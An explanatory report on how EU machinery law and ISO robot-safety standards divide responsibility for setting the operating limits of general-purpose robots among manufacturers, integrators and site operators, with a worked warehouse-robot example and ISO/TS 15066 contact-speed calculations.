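# Who gets to set the operating limits of general-purpose robots

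## What operating limits are and who takes part in setting them

A robot's operating limits are the bounds within which someone has judged it safe. They cover the tasks it may do, the places and people it may do them near, the speed, force and load it may use, and how long it may stay in service. Every machine has such limits, but they attract little attention on a bread slicer, which can do only the job its maker built it for. They matter much more for a general-purpose robot, which its maker sells for many tasks and its user can assign to new ones after purchase, often by giving a spoken or written instruction to an AI model. Such a robot may be physically able to do many things that nobody has assessed for safety.

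In the EU, the manufacturer has the first duty to set a machine's limits. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually known as the Machinery Regulation, requires the manufacturer to begin its risk assessment by determining those limits, and only then to identify the hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, and reduce them. The limits come first because nobody can list a machine's hazards without settling what it will do and who will be near it. But other parties usually have a say too, and a robot that can change jobs after the sale makes this arrangement harder to apply.

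### Limits of use, space and time

Machine-safety engineers sort limits into three main kinds: limits of use, space and time. The scheme comes from ISO 12100, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard on assessing the risks of machinery (ISO, 2010). A draft revision of the 2010 edition keeps all three kinds and lists what each should cover.

Use limits cover the intended use, which follows the manufacturer's instructions, and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which departs from those instructions but may result from readily predictable human behaviour. They also cover the age, strength, eyesight and training of the people involved, and who else might be nearby. ISO's draft separates bystanders by how much they know. Workers at the next machine probably understand the hazard, office staff may know the site's safety rules but not the machine, and a visiting child knows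 neither. For machines with AI, the draft adds limits on the AI itself, such as the type of data its developers trained it on.

Load is the easiest use limit to put a number on. Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot from the US company Agility Robotics, can handle up to 35 pounds (about 16 kg), according to Contrary Research's *Agility Robotics*. That figure is a capability rather than a use limit. A manufacturer may set the limit lower than the motors allow, for instance because a heavier load takes longer to stop or would do more harm if it fell. An owner who sees the robot easily lift more may see no reason to respect the lower figure.

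Space limits cover the machine's range of movement, the room people need to operate and repair it, the position from which they control it, and its connection to a power supply. Suppose a robot's arms reach 1.2 metres from its body. If the robot is bolted to the floor, a painted line or a fence can mark that limit. If it is mobile, the area within its reach moves with it, so its space limits must also specify which aisles and rooms it may enter.

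Time limits cover the intended lifetime of the machine, or of parts that wear out, and the recommended service intervals. In an invented example, a manufacturer might declare a lifetime of ten years for the machine and a shorter one for its brakes. ISO's draft also has a category for other limits, including the materials the machine handles, the cleanliness of the site, the temperature, and whether the machine can work outdoors.

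This scheme has no separate category for speed and force. They mostly follow from the other limits through the risk assessment. An arm that is safe at full speed behind a fence may have to move far more slowly, or stop, when a person can walk up to it. A change to one limit therefore often affects the others. Letting people into the room is formally a change to the use and space limits, but it can also make the old speed unsafe, even if the robot itself hasn't changed.

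### The parties and what each decides

The manufacturer is whoever makes a machine and sells it under their own name, or makes it for their own use. The manufacturer decides what the robot is for and designs it to be safe for that use.

The integrator combines the robot with tools, workpieces, software and safeguards for a particular job, and decides the limits for that job. The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, follows the same division of labour. Its first part, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the robot alone. The second part covers the robot application, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece, program and intended task. ISO split the standard because the hazards of an industrial robot vary with its use. For example, a bare arm has no sharp edge, but an arm fitted with a knife does.

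The site operator is the business or household that uses the robot, such as a warehouse company. It decides which of the permitted tasks the robot does from day to day and who may go near it. In the Machinery Regulation, however, an "operator" is a person who installs, runs, cleans, repairs or moves a machine, such as the warehouse's maintenance technician. An "economic operator" is the manufacturer, its authorised representative, an importer or a distributor.

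The certifier, which EU law calls a notified body, is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to decide whether products meet the legal requirements before they go on sale. It is involved only for certain listed categories of machine. For other machines, the manufacturer alone makes that decision.

Rule-makers decide what requirements the limits must satisfy. In the EU, the Parliament and the Council pass the legislation, and the Commission can fill in parts of it. Standards bodies such as ISO are also rule-makers, although their rules do not bind anyone directly. The EU also lets national governments set rules to protect people who install or use machinery, as long as those rules do not permit changes to the machine that conflict with the Regulation.

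One company can hold several of these positions at once. A carmaker that builds a robot for its own assembly line is both the manufacturer and the site operator. A site operator can also legally become the manufacturer without meaning to, by making what the Regulation calls a "substantial modification".

### Binding law, voluntary standards and the CE marking

These parties work under two layers of rules, the upper of which is law. The essential health and safety requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation are mandatory and mostly general. For example, a control system must prevent hazardous situations, and no moving part may fall off or fly out. The requirements do not cover details such as how many newtons of force an arm may exert against a person's shoulder.

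European standards organisations supply most of the technical detail through harmonised standards, which they draft at the Commission's request, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary from EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace-safety agency. Standards are voluntary, so a manufacturer can legally ignore ISO 10218 if its robot meets the essential requirements some other way.

A voluntary standard gets its weight from the presumption of conformity. The Commission asks a European standards organisation for a standard, assesses the result, and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a product which meets the standard also meets the law, but only the legal requirements that the standard covers. When the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) adopted ISO 12100, as published by ISO (2010), as a European standard, it added an annex explaining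 how this worked under the older machinery law. The presumption arises once the Official Journal cites the standard and at least one member state has adopted it, and it holds only within the standard's scope. A manufacturer can take another route, but then it has to show without the presumption that its design meets the legal requirements. Most companies prefer to follow the standard, so a figure in it can determine a robot's speed or force almost as firmly as a statute.

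Despite the presumption, if a member state finds that a machine meets all the essential requirements but still endangers people, it must require the responsible company to remove the risk, or to withdraw or recall the machine.

The CE marking, the letters "CE" on the machine, is the manufacturer's own statement that the product meets the EU requirements. It is not a certificate from a public authority, though people often mistake it for one. Before the machine reaches the market, the manufacturer assesses the risks, designs the machine accordingly, compiles the technical documentation and carries out the conformity assessment, with a notified body where the law requires one. The manufacturer then signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the machine's compliance, and adds the marking. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number normally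 follows the letters.

Some robots are sold without a CE marking under machinery law. Partly completed machinery is an assembly that cannot by itself perform a specific application and whose only purpose is to become part of a machine. Its manufacturer signs a declaration of incorporation and supplies assembly instructions instead of adding the marking. ISO treats the industrial robot in the first part of ISO 10218 as partly completed machinery. The marking is added later, when someone has built the robot into a working machine and declares the whole machine safe.

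The European Union requires a machine to meet the essential requirements when its users install and maintain it properly and use it as intended or under reasonably foreseeable conditions. The CE marking is therefore evidence of a robot's safety only within its operating limits and a margin beyond them for predictable human behaviour.

### From the Directive to the Regulation

The EU is about to replace the Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC) with the Machinery Regulation. The Directive has been mandatory since 2009, according to the Irish standards body NSAI (2024), and as of December 2026 it still governs machines entering the EU market. On 20 January 2027, the Directive ends and the Regulation starts to apply. The Regulation will bind companies directly, with the same text in every member state, whereas the Directive works through the national laws that member states pass to implement it.

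The changeover from the Directive to the Regulation has no period of overlap. According to *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide by the German certifier TÜV NORD, machines that enter the market up to and including 19 January 2027 must comply with the Directive. The law that applies depends on when the manufacturer or importer first supplies each machine in the EU, so two robots of the same model supplied a day apart can come under different laws. Robots that entered the market lawfully under the Directive may stay on the market, and type-examination certificates issued under the Directive remain valid until they expire. Parts of the Regulation already apply, including the rules on notified bodies (since 20 January 2024) and the duty of member states to set penalties (since 20 October 2026).

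Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment of July 2026, kept the January date but requires the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI systems to Annex III, to apply by 2 August 2028. The aim is for machine makers to find those technical requirements in machinery law rather than in the EU's separate AI Act. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, cautions that the real effect depends on the content of these future acts. Until those acts take effect, the existing requirements of Annex III apply in full.

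### How a general-purpose robot differs from a welding arm

Both laws fit a welding arm well. A factory buys the arm to weld one family of parts. An integrator bolts it down, fits a torch, programs the path, puts a fence around it and works out the limits for that job. If the factory later wants the arm to stack crates, it needs a new gripper, a new program and probably a new layout, so it calls an engineer. This acts as a safety measure, though nobody designed it as one, because a change of task brings in a person whose job includes asking whether the old limits still hold.

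A general-purpose robot gets its task after it is sold, and the task may be given as a sentence. Because the hardware stays the same and nobody has to write a program, there may no longer be an occasion for an engineer to check the limits. The legal definitions also become harder to apply. The Machinery Regulation's main definition of machinery is a set of linked parts joined together "for a specific application", and a machine that lacks only its software still counts if that software is for "the specific application foreseen by the manufacturer". The application is obvious for a welding cell, but for a robot sold as a helper for anything, it has to come from what the manufacturer declares.

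General-purpose robots are at work, though so far on narrow jobs. *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina* (Boeriu, 2026) reported that Figure 03, a humanoid from the US company Figure AI, had taken over parts sequencing at BMW's Spartanburg plant, putting components in the order in which the assembly line needs them. The same month, BMW began a pilot phase with humanoids in battery assembly and component production at its Leipzig plant, according to *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (dpa-AFX, 2026). *BMW Wants To Replace Factory Workers With Human-Shaped Robots* (King, 2026) noted that the robot in BMW's pilot can have a variety of tools fitted to its hands. The German trade magazine Autohaus headlined its article on the Leipzig trial *Einmal beibringen, überall können*, roughly "teach it once, and it can do it everywhere". EU machinery law covers the Leipzig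 plant but not the one in South Carolina.

Agility Robotics also describes its humanoid, Digit, as general-purpose. The company's *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* reports a milestone reached in November 2025 at a warehouse of the logistics firm GXO, where the robot repeats one task, moving totes, the plastic boxes that warehouses use for goods. Agility's engineers map a site and configure the tasks before Digit starts work there, which makes it closer to the welding arm than "general-purpose" suggests. Robots that an owner can freely redirect by talking to them are still advertised more often than they are seen on factory floors, but the present division of authority looks least prepared for them.

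### The warehouse robot

An invented example shows how the rules apply. A manufacturer sells a mobile robot with two arms and declares its intended use as moving plastic boxes of up to 5 kg in a warehouse closed to the public. The arms reach 1.2 metres, and the declared lifetime is ten years. The user assigns tasks through spoken or written instructions. A company buys the robot and uses it as declared in its own warehouse. Later, the company wants it to carry loads of 15 kg and pass tools to people.

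## How the manufacturer declares what the robot is for

The warehouse robot's 5 kg limit began as its manufacturer's choice. The company could have declared 15 kg, or allowed the robot to pass tools to people, if it had been ready to do the safety work for those uses. EU law lets manufacturers choose what a machine is for, but it also makes them deal with some uses they did not choose. These rules are fairly easy to apply to a machine with one obvious job. With a robot that takes spoken requests, it is harder to know which uses a manufacturer can exclude by writing a narrow manual, and it is not obvious that the robot counts as machinery.

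### From the risk assessment to the signature

Annex III of the EU Machinery Regulation requires a risk assessment that starts with the machine's limits. For the warehouse robot, the manufacturer would write down the boxes it is meant to handle, the closed warehouse and the trained staff, but also the possibility that a shift worker sends it to fetch an 8 kg box because the trolley is broken. Next, the manufacturer identifies hazards, such as an arm striking someone, a box falling on a foot, or the robot tipping over while reaching for a high shelf. It then estimates each risk from how bad the injury could be and how likely it is, decides which risks it must reduce, and reduces them. It may have to repeat these steps several times, since a heavier base that keeps the robot from tipping also makes it harder to stop.

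The manufacturer must reduce risks in a fixed order. It must first design the robot to eliminate the hazard or make the risk as small as possible, for instance by using motors too weak to lift a dangerous load. It must then address the remaining risks with protective measures, such as a sensor that stops the arms when someone comes close. It may rely on informing users and specifying training or protective equipment only for the risks that are still left. A load limit that exists only in the manual belongs to this last step. Printing "maximum 5 kg" is therefore not enough if a 15 kg load is dangerous and the manufacturer could have built the robot so that it cannot pick one up.

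If the manufacturer intends the robot's behaviour to change through machine learning, it must also assess the hazards of that change, as far as it can foresee them when the robot enters the market. The Regulation's preamble extends this duty to software updates that the manufacturer already foresees at that time. A company that plans to add shelf cleaning in a later update should therefore assess that update before selling the robot.

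After the risk assessment, the manufacturer writes the instructions for use. These must describe the intended use and warn against misuse that experience has shown might occur. They must also cover the remaining risks, any necessary training, the conditions in which the robot stays stable, and the essential characteristics of tools that may be fitted to it. The tool requirement is routine for a drill press, but listing the tools a two-handed robot may use comes close to listing the jobs it may do.

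After the conformity assessment, the manufacturer signs the EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep with the technical documentation for at least ten years. If it supplies the instructions digitally, it must keep them online for the machine's expected lifetime, and for at least ten years after the machine enters the market. Anyone who investigates an accident should therefore be able to find out what the manufacturer declared.

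### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

The European Union bases intended use on the manufacturer's instructions, so the manufacturer sets a robot's first limits by describing what it is for. If the warehouse robot's manual describes moving boxes of up to 5 kg, moving a 6 kg box is not intended use, even if the arms can do it easily.

The manufacturer's duties extend beyond that boundary to reasonably foreseeable misuse. Misuse is reasonably foreseeable if the behaviour behind it is "readily predictable", and prohibiting that behaviour does not by itself make it less predictable. The company in the example wants its robot to carry 15 kg, as many buyers would, since the heavier boxes stand on the next shelf and giving the order takes one sentence. If the motors can lift the load, it would be hard to argue that this was unpredictable. It is less clear whether passing tools to people is readily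 predictable. That depends on how near the staff work, whether the grippers suit tools, and what the manufacturer showed customers before the sale.

A manufacturer can either make a foreseeable misuse safe or prevent it. For example, it can build a robot that carries 15 kg safely, or one that stops when the load exceeds 5 kg. Annex III requires a design that prevents "abnormal use if such use would engender a risk".

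Taken literally, that duty has no limit, because people can find a dangerous use for almost anything. Most essential requirements apply only if the hazard exists under the conditions the manufacturer foresees or in foreseeable abnormal situations, but the lawmakers expressly exempted the design principles, including this one, from that restriction. Another clause does limit the duty. If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective fully, the design need only come as close to it as possible. The paragraph on abnormal use also opens with reasonably foreseeable misuse, so "abnormal use" probably means much the same thing. Even on this narrower reading, the manufacturer has to do more than warn.

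The shape of a conventional machine's parts rules out many jobs, since a welding torch, for example, cannot pick up a box. A general-purpose robot uses the same hands for permitted and forbidden jobs, so preventing the forbidden ones depends mostly on its control system. Annex III requires that system to keep a self-evolving robot within "its defined task and movement space", so somebody has to define the task first. If the manufacturer declares only "general assistance", the engineers have no specific limits to build into the control system.

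A manufacturer that writes "for professional use only" still has some responsibility towards untrained users. If non-professionals can foreseeably use the robot, the manufacturer must supply, on paper, the information essential for starting it up and using it safely, even if it never meant to sell to them. The European Union adds in the preamble that the design should take account of consumers' lack of knowledge and experience, including where a machine normally provides a service to consumers. A robot that serves drinks in a hotel might be an example.

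### Whether a general-purpose robot is machinery

All of this assumes that the robot counts as machinery, which a manufacturer might dispute. The main definition of machinery covers machines made "for a specific application", and a general-purpose robot arguably doesn't have a specific application.

This argument is weaker than it looks. In the preamble, the European Union explains a specific application as "the well-defined operations for which the product is designed". The word "operations" is plural, so a machine can have several. The European Commission's guide to the old Machinery Directive gave examples as broad as packaging materials and moving objects or people. The lawmakers clearly had adaptable machines in mind too, since the preamble describes machinery that can learn new actions and may work in unstructured places such as construction sites. They updated the law partly for such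 machines, so it would be strange if a robot fell outside it by learning a second job. The operations must still be well-defined, which allows moving boxes and folding towels but not doing whatever the owner asks.

A robot can come under the Regulation in any of the following ways, and the choice affects who declares its purpose.

| Legal category | When it fits | What the robot's maker signs | Who declares the final intended use |
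| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete machinery | The robot can do at least one defined job as delivered | Declaration of conformity | The robot's maker |
| Machinery missing only its software | The hardware is complete, and the missing software is for an application that the maker foresaw | Declaration of conformity | The robot's maker |
| Partly completed machinery | The robot cannot do a defined job by itself, and its only purpose is to become part of a machine | Declaration of incorporation | Whoever completes the machine |

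A robot that comes with hands, a controller and a job it can already do naturally counts as complete machinery. The warehouse robot is in this category, and its buyer can use it as declared without signing anything.

The Regulation's category for assemblies missing only software is new, and its wording changed during the legislative process. The Commission's 2021 proposal, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*, referred to software "intended for its specific application". The final text refers to software for the specific application "foreseen by the manufacturer", and the preamble links that application to the machine's conformity assessment. A company that ships robot bodies and sells "skills" as later downloads therefore cannot treat the bodies as incomplete and leave the safety work to its customers. It must assess each body together with the skills it foresees.

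The final wording fits less well when another company sells a skill for a job that the robot's maker never considered and so did not assess. A physical attachment that gave the robot a new function would usually count as "interchangeable equipment" and need its own conformity assessment and CE marking. In its guide to the Directive, the European Commission expects that assessment to cover the attachment in combination with the machines it fits. The Regulation defines interchangeable equipment as a device that the operator assembles with the machine, a definition that hardly fits downloaded software. Software counts as a product in its own right only if it performs a safety function and a company sells it independently. A new gripper may therefore need an assessment that a new skill does not, even though the skill may change the robot's job more.

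### ISO 10218-1:2025 and the incomplete robot

ISO 10218-1, the standard most likely to guide a robot maker, treats the robot as partly completed machinery. The 2025 edition, which replaced the 2011 edition, has clauses on monitoring speed, limiting motion, and stopping. It also sorts robots into two classes for functional safety, which concerns the reliability of the systems that reduce risk. For Class I robots, ISO added a test of the maximum force each manipulator can exert.

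ISO also added material to the new edition from ISO/TS 15066, its 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, but it avoids the term "collaborative robot" there because, it says, only an application can be developed and validated as collaborative. By this reasoning, a company that advertises a general-purpose robot as safe around people is claiming too much, because it can properly make that claim only about a particular application.

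In its guide to the Directive, the European Commission agrees with ISO's classification for most industrial robots, because they usually have no specific application until someone builds them into a machine. The exception is what it calls a "stand and function alone-robot", which has an end-effector (the gripper or tool at the end of the arm) and a control system, so it can perform a specific application by itself. A humanoid with hands and its own controller looks much more like this exception than like a bare robot arm.

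The Regulation's wording supports the same conclusion. According to the preamble, partly completed machinery needs "further construction" before it can do its job, and telling a robot to clear a table is not construction. A maker also cannot put a robot in this category by leaving out the safety equipment, because the Commission's guide treats a machine that lacks only its guards or safety components as an unfinished machine that nobody may sell in the EU.

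Makers still have a commercial reason to sell robots as complete machinery. If the warehouse robot were partly completed machinery, the company that bought it would have to finish it, assess the risks of the finished machine and sign for it before using it, or pay an integrator to do so. Even then, the robot's maker would have to say something about its purpose. ISO's requirements for the instruction handbook include a clause on intended use, and the European Union requires makers of partly completed machinery to assess risks under the same general principles as other machinery makers. They may leave aside only the requirements that cannot be met until someone builds the robot into a machine.

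ISO 10218 is also limited to workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults. The closed warehouse in the example qualifies, but a supermarket or a home does not, so a manufacturer that sells the same robot for use in all three cannot rely on this standard for all of them.

The Commission is preparing a guide to the new Regulation that may address some of these questions. IBF Solutions, a company that sells CE-marking software, keeps a running summary titled *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. It reports that, as of 11 November 2026, member states' experts and the Commission had approved four chapters, on cybersecurity and control systems, seats and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. None deals with what counts as machinery. The drafters were still working on autonomous mobile machines and AI-supported safety functions. The finished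 guide will not be binding. Commission officials confirmed at a meeting in April that it is purely supportive, according to the draft minutes, the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). In a discussion of seat belts at the same meeting, member states warned that courts would ultimately follow the legal text.

### Declaring the robot a household appliance

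A manufacturer that sells robots for home use may be able to keep them outside the European Union's Machinery Regulation. The regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use, other than electrically operated furniture, insofar as they fall under the Low Voltage Directive or the Radio Equipment Directive. The old Machinery Directive has a similar exclusion but refers only to the Low Voltage Directive.

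The addition of radio equipment to the exclusion matters for battery-powered robots. The old exclusion depended on the low-voltage law, which starts at 75 volts for direct current, so it might not apply to a robot with a lower supply voltage. The new exclusion can also apply to a robot that counts as radio equipment. The European Union notes in the preamble that a washing machine with Wi-Fi counts, and a household robot with Wi-Fi presumably would too.

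Whether a general-purpose robot counts as a household appliance is less certain. The European Commission's guide to the Directive describes these appliances as equipment for housekeeping functions such as washing, cleaning and cooking. Dishwashers, vacuum cleaners and hair dryers qualify, but electric gardening machinery and power tools for building or repair work at home do not. A robot that only cleans and cooks probably falls under the exclusion, but the case is weaker if its maker also offers it for trimming hedges or putting up shelves. The Commission classifies appliances by the job each one does, so a robot that changes jobs during the day is hard to classify.

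The appliance must also be for private individuals to use at home. According to the Commission, this depends on the use the manufacturer states in its product information or declaration of conformity, even though a business may buy a domestic model. The Commission adds that this statement must accurately reflect the foreseeable use. A company that labels its robot "domestic" but sells fifty to a hotel chain would have trouble defending the label.

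If the exclusion applied, the robot would have to meet the low-voltage or radio law, but its maker would not have to do the risk assessment in Annex III or meet the Regulation's requirements for self-evolving machines. Oddly, the law that the EU updated for learning machines would then cover a robot working among trained adults in a warehouse but not a similar robot in a kitchen with small children. Regulators may well read the exclusion narrowly for this reason, at least for a robot that does much more than housework.

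### A narrow or a broad declaration

Suppose the warehouse robot's manufacturer is deciding whether to declare the robot for 5 kg boxes only, or also for 15 kg loads and passing tools to people. The broader declaration requires much more work. A 15 kg box falls with three times the energy of a 5 kg box dropped from the same height, and it also affects the robot's balance and stopping distance. Passing tools brings the gripper within reach of a person's hands, so the manufacturer can no longer reduce the risk by keeping people away from the arms. It may have to slow the arms down, which would annoy customers who only want boxes moved.

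The narrow declaration is cheaper for the manufacturer, but by less than it seems, because the manufacturer still has to assess the 15 kg load if it is a foreseeable misuse. The goal changes from making the robot safe while it carries the load to preventing it from carrying the load, or at least preventing injuries when someone tries. Blocking a use is often easier than making it safe, so a narrow declaration can still be a sensible choice. Customers lose some flexibility, because a new job that the broad declaration would cover can fall outside the instructions.

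A declaration can also be too broad. "Assistance with workplace tasks", for example, gives the manufacturer no basis for listing hazards. The manufacturer would probably do better to describe the conditions under which the robot may work, rather than every task. The declaration might allow the robot to handle any rigid object of up to 5 kg with no blade and no hot contents, indoors, with only trained adults within three metres. The robot could then sort parts in the morning and clear a canteen store in the afternoon, both within its intended use. The manufacturer could test the robot under those conditions, and the control system would have definite limits to enforce.

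A company can also describe its robot much more broadly than the jobs it sets the robot up to do, as Agility Robotics does with Digit. The difference matters little until owners can assign tasks themselves instead of leaving the setup to the company's engineers.

### Whether advertising makes every use foreseeable

A manufacturer that advertises a robot as able to do almost anything will find it harder to rely on a narrow manual. If a promotional film shows the robot chopping vegetables, the manufacturer can predict that some buyers will ask it to do so. The same reasoning seems to apply to a promise that the robot will do whatever its owner asks. Almost any request is then predictable, so the manufacturer has to assess nearly every use and prevent the dangerous ones, and prohibiting them in the manual would be no defence.

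The European Union also prohibits sales literature from contradicting the health and safety guidance in the instructions for use. A promotional film in which the robot hands a knife to a child would breach this rule if the instructions require owners to keep children away, even if no one imitates what it shows.

A manufacturer could reply that it can easily predict that owners will try something outside the manual, but much less easily what they will try. A risk assessment needs a particular hazard, with a severity and a probability, and "almost anything" provides neither. The lawmakers wrote "readily predictable", and "readily" must exclude some uses. If a broad claim about what a robot can do made every use foreseeable, no company could finish the assessment for a general-purpose robot.

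This reply works for strange uses, such as having the robot hold up a sagging ceiling, but it works less well for most requests, because the requests vary far more than the hazards do. A manufacturer can predict that owners will hand a robot things that are too heavy, too hot or too sharp, and that some will ask it to help lift a person, even if it cannot predict that a particular owner will want an aquarium moved. It can assess those hazards without a list of every task. A broad advertisement therefore makes most of the common hazards foreseeable, though probably not every task, and the manufacturer then has to address those hazards in the design where it can. Whether a robot that fails in this respect is also defective is a separate question for product liability law.

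What a manufacturer can foresee also changes as it sells more robots. It must warn against misuses that experience has shown might occur. Each robot has to comply when it enters the market, including later units of an existing model. If the manufacturer learns that many of the first hundred buyers have the warehouse robot pass tools to their staff, it can hardly call that use unforeseeable when it sells the next hundred robots.

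## How the integrator sets limits for a particular task

The manufacturer declared the warehouse robot's limits but has probably never seen the warehouse. It does not know whether a box could pin someone against the racking, or whether staff walk down the robot's aisle. With a conventional industrial robot, the integrator deals with these risks when it builds the robot into a working installation. ISO 10218-2:2025, the second part of ISO's industrial robot standard, covers that work. A robot that takes spoken tasks needs most of the same work, but it is much less clear who should do it.

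### From risk assessment to handover

The integrator starts by assessing the risks of the robot application. ISO gives no complete list of hazards, because they differ too much between applications. In its example, a robot carrying a small hot metal bolt is more dangerous than one carrying a large box of paper tissues. The integrator must also consider any misuse that it can reasonably foresee. An integrator who has walked around the warehouse can foresee that people will take a shortcut at lunchtime, even if the manufacturer could not.

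The integrator then chooses safeguards. An application together with its safeguards is called a "robot cell", which need not have a fence. Light curtains, scanners or the robot's own safety functions can protect people instead, according to Nelson Shea (2025) in *Warning! Explicit Content*. Shea works for the robot maker Universal Robots and convenes the ISO working group on industrial robot safety. The integrator also sets the restricted space, which is the part of the robot's reach that limiting devices confine it to. Another setting is the payload, which the controller uses to calculate forces. If the payload is set to 5 kg but the robot carries 15 kg, those calculations can be wrong. A few safety functions are compulsory, including a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s, according to IBF Solutions.

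The next step is validation, which means checking that the finished application is safe in practice. ISO has separate clauses on validating the guards and protective devices, the settings of the safety functions, and the limits on contact with people. For example, if the integrator sets a speed limit of 0.5 m/s, someone has to check that the arm stays below it.

Finally, the integrator gives the site operator the information for use. According to Nelson Shea, this includes a handbook that covers the whole cell, its intended use, the limits on its range of motion, how to install it and what training people need. The operator then has a second statement of intended use, narrower than the robot maker's and written for one installation.

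The ISO standard covers only part of what the warehouse robot does. It includes robots fixed to mobile platforms but excludes the hazards of the platform's movement, so an integrator can use it for the arms and needs another standard for the driving. It also excludes lifting or transporting people, so it doesn't apply if someone asks the robot to pick up an injured colleague.

### Why only an application can be collaborative

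ISO reserves the word "collaborative" for applications because the same arm can be safe with one tool and dangerous with another. The arm's maker can supply only what ISO 10218-1 calls "capabilities for collaborative applications", such as a function that limits force.

ISO moved most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 into ISO 10218-2, which now has clauses on guiding a robot by hand, keeping a protective distance, and limiting contact force. The contact limits went into an annex unchanged, according to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. ISO labels that annex "informative", meaning it offers guidance, while the annex on protective distance is "normative" and contains requirements. Nelson Shea expects ISO/TS 15066 to become a standard of its own. In the United States, the revised national standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06, also defines safety at the level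 of the application, according to Manufacturing Dive.

### How fast a robot may touch someone

Limiting the force of contact, which ISO calls power and force limiting, allows a moving robot to touch a person as long as the contact stays below a threshold for the part of the body involved. The integrator has to turn that threshold into a speed. The calculation uses these quantities:

- v is the robot's speed relative to the person just before contact, in metres per second.
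- F is the largest force allowed on that part of the body, in newtons.
- k is the stiffness of that part of the body, in newtons per metre.
- m_H is the effective mass of that part of the body, in kilograms.
- m_R is the effective mass of the robot, in kilograms.
- M is the total mass of the robot's moving parts, and m_L is the mass of its payload, including the tool and workpiece.

ISO treats the collision as two masses meeting through a spring, the spring being the person's flesh. As the flesh compresses, the robot slows down and the person's body speeds up until both move at the same speed. The compression and the force are greatest at that moment. Because momentum is conserved, the shared speed is m_R·v / (m_R + m_H). The two masses then have less kinetic energy than the robot had before contact, and the difference is ½μv², where μ is the "reduced mass" of the pair:

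μ = (1/m_H + 1/m_R)⁻¹

The missing energy is in the spring. A spring under a force F stores F²/(2k), so the largest safe speed is the one at which ½μv² = F²/(2k). This gives:

v = F / √(μk)

The robot's effective mass comes from a simpler rule, m_R = M/2 + m_L, where M is the total mass of the moving parts and m_L is the payload. The rule counts only half of M as a rough allowance for parts near the shoulder, which move more slowly than the gripper. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) notes that the rule is known to give conservative results.

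Suppose the warehouse robot's moving parts weigh 20 kg, its base is parked, and the flat side of the box it is holding bumps a worker's chest. For the chest, ISO/TS 15066 gives a force limit of 140 N in sustained contact and 280 N in brief contact. It also gives a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and an effective mass of 40 kg. With a 5 kg box, and ignoring the gripper's weight, m_R is 15 kg and μ is about 10.9 kg. The speed limit is then 280 / √(10.9 × 25,000), or about 0.54 m/s. With a 15 kg box, m_R rises to 25 kg and μ to about 15.4 kg, and the limit falls to about 0.45 m/s.

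Tripling the load therefore lowers the limit by only about 16%. The effect is small because μ can never exceed m_H, the person's own mass. Even for an extremely heavy robot, the formula gives a limit of 0.28 m/s for contact with the chest. But the calculation covers only the peak force on the tissue. Zanella and colleagues point out that a heavy robot still has energy left after the impact and can keep pushing the person, who might then fall.

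A person trapped against a shelf is in more danger because they cannot move away, and for this case Zanella and colleagues recommend treating m_H as infinite, which makes μ equal to m_R, and using the lower limit for sustained contact. The table applies both versions to the warehouse robot. The figures for the hand use the same force limits as those for the chest. They also use the effective mass of 0.6 kg and stiffness of 75,000 N/m that Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, take from the specification.

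| Contact | Limit with a 5 kg load | Limit with a 15 kg load |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chest, free to move | 0.54 m/s | 0.45 m/s |
| Chest, trapped | 0.23 m/s | 0.18 m/s |
| Hand, free to move | 1.35 m/s | 1.34 m/s |
| Hand, trapped | 0.13 m/s | 0.10 m/s |

The load matters much less here than whether the person can move away. The limit for a trapped hand is lower by a factor of ten or more. This is a particular problem when a robot passes tools to people, because their hands will be close to the gripper and may have a shelf or workbench just behind them. An integrator can see such obstacles on site, whereas a manufacturer cannot know about them from the robot's design.

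### Where the body values come from

Most of the thresholds mark the point at which pressure starts to hurt, well before it causes an injury. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the Institute for Occupational Safety and Health of the German Social Accident Insurance (IFA) began by searching the literature and databases on injuries. The University of Mainz then measured pain thresholds in 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body by slowly pressing a small probe against the skin.

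That study covered only slow, sustained pressure. Other research suggested that people tolerate brief loads better, so ISO doubled the limits for contacts shorter than half a second, except on the skull, forehead and face.

ISO derives the effective masses by adjusting anatomical data. A typical man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but ISO uses 2 kg because part of the upper arm moves with it, as Zanella and colleagues explain. For the thigh it uses 75 kg, roughly the weight of a whole person, because someone standing on a leg cannot pull it away.

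ISO/TS 15066 appeared before researchers had a full set of verified values, so most of its limits were provisional, according to Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*. Their teams in Magdeburg spent several years measuring the missing values. They pressed or struck each volunteer with increasing force until the volunteer reported slight pain. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense their muscles before a blow. The researchers collected about 29,000 results but never tested the neck muscle, because a blow there could knock someone unconscious.

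### Small contact areas and sharp tools

A force that is harmless when spread across the side of a box can hurt a great deal at its corner. ISO therefore sets both a force limit and a pressure limit for each part of the body, and the robot has to meet both. If p is the pressure limit and A is the contact area, the allowed force is the smaller of p × A and the force limit, so it grows with the area only until it reaches the force limit.

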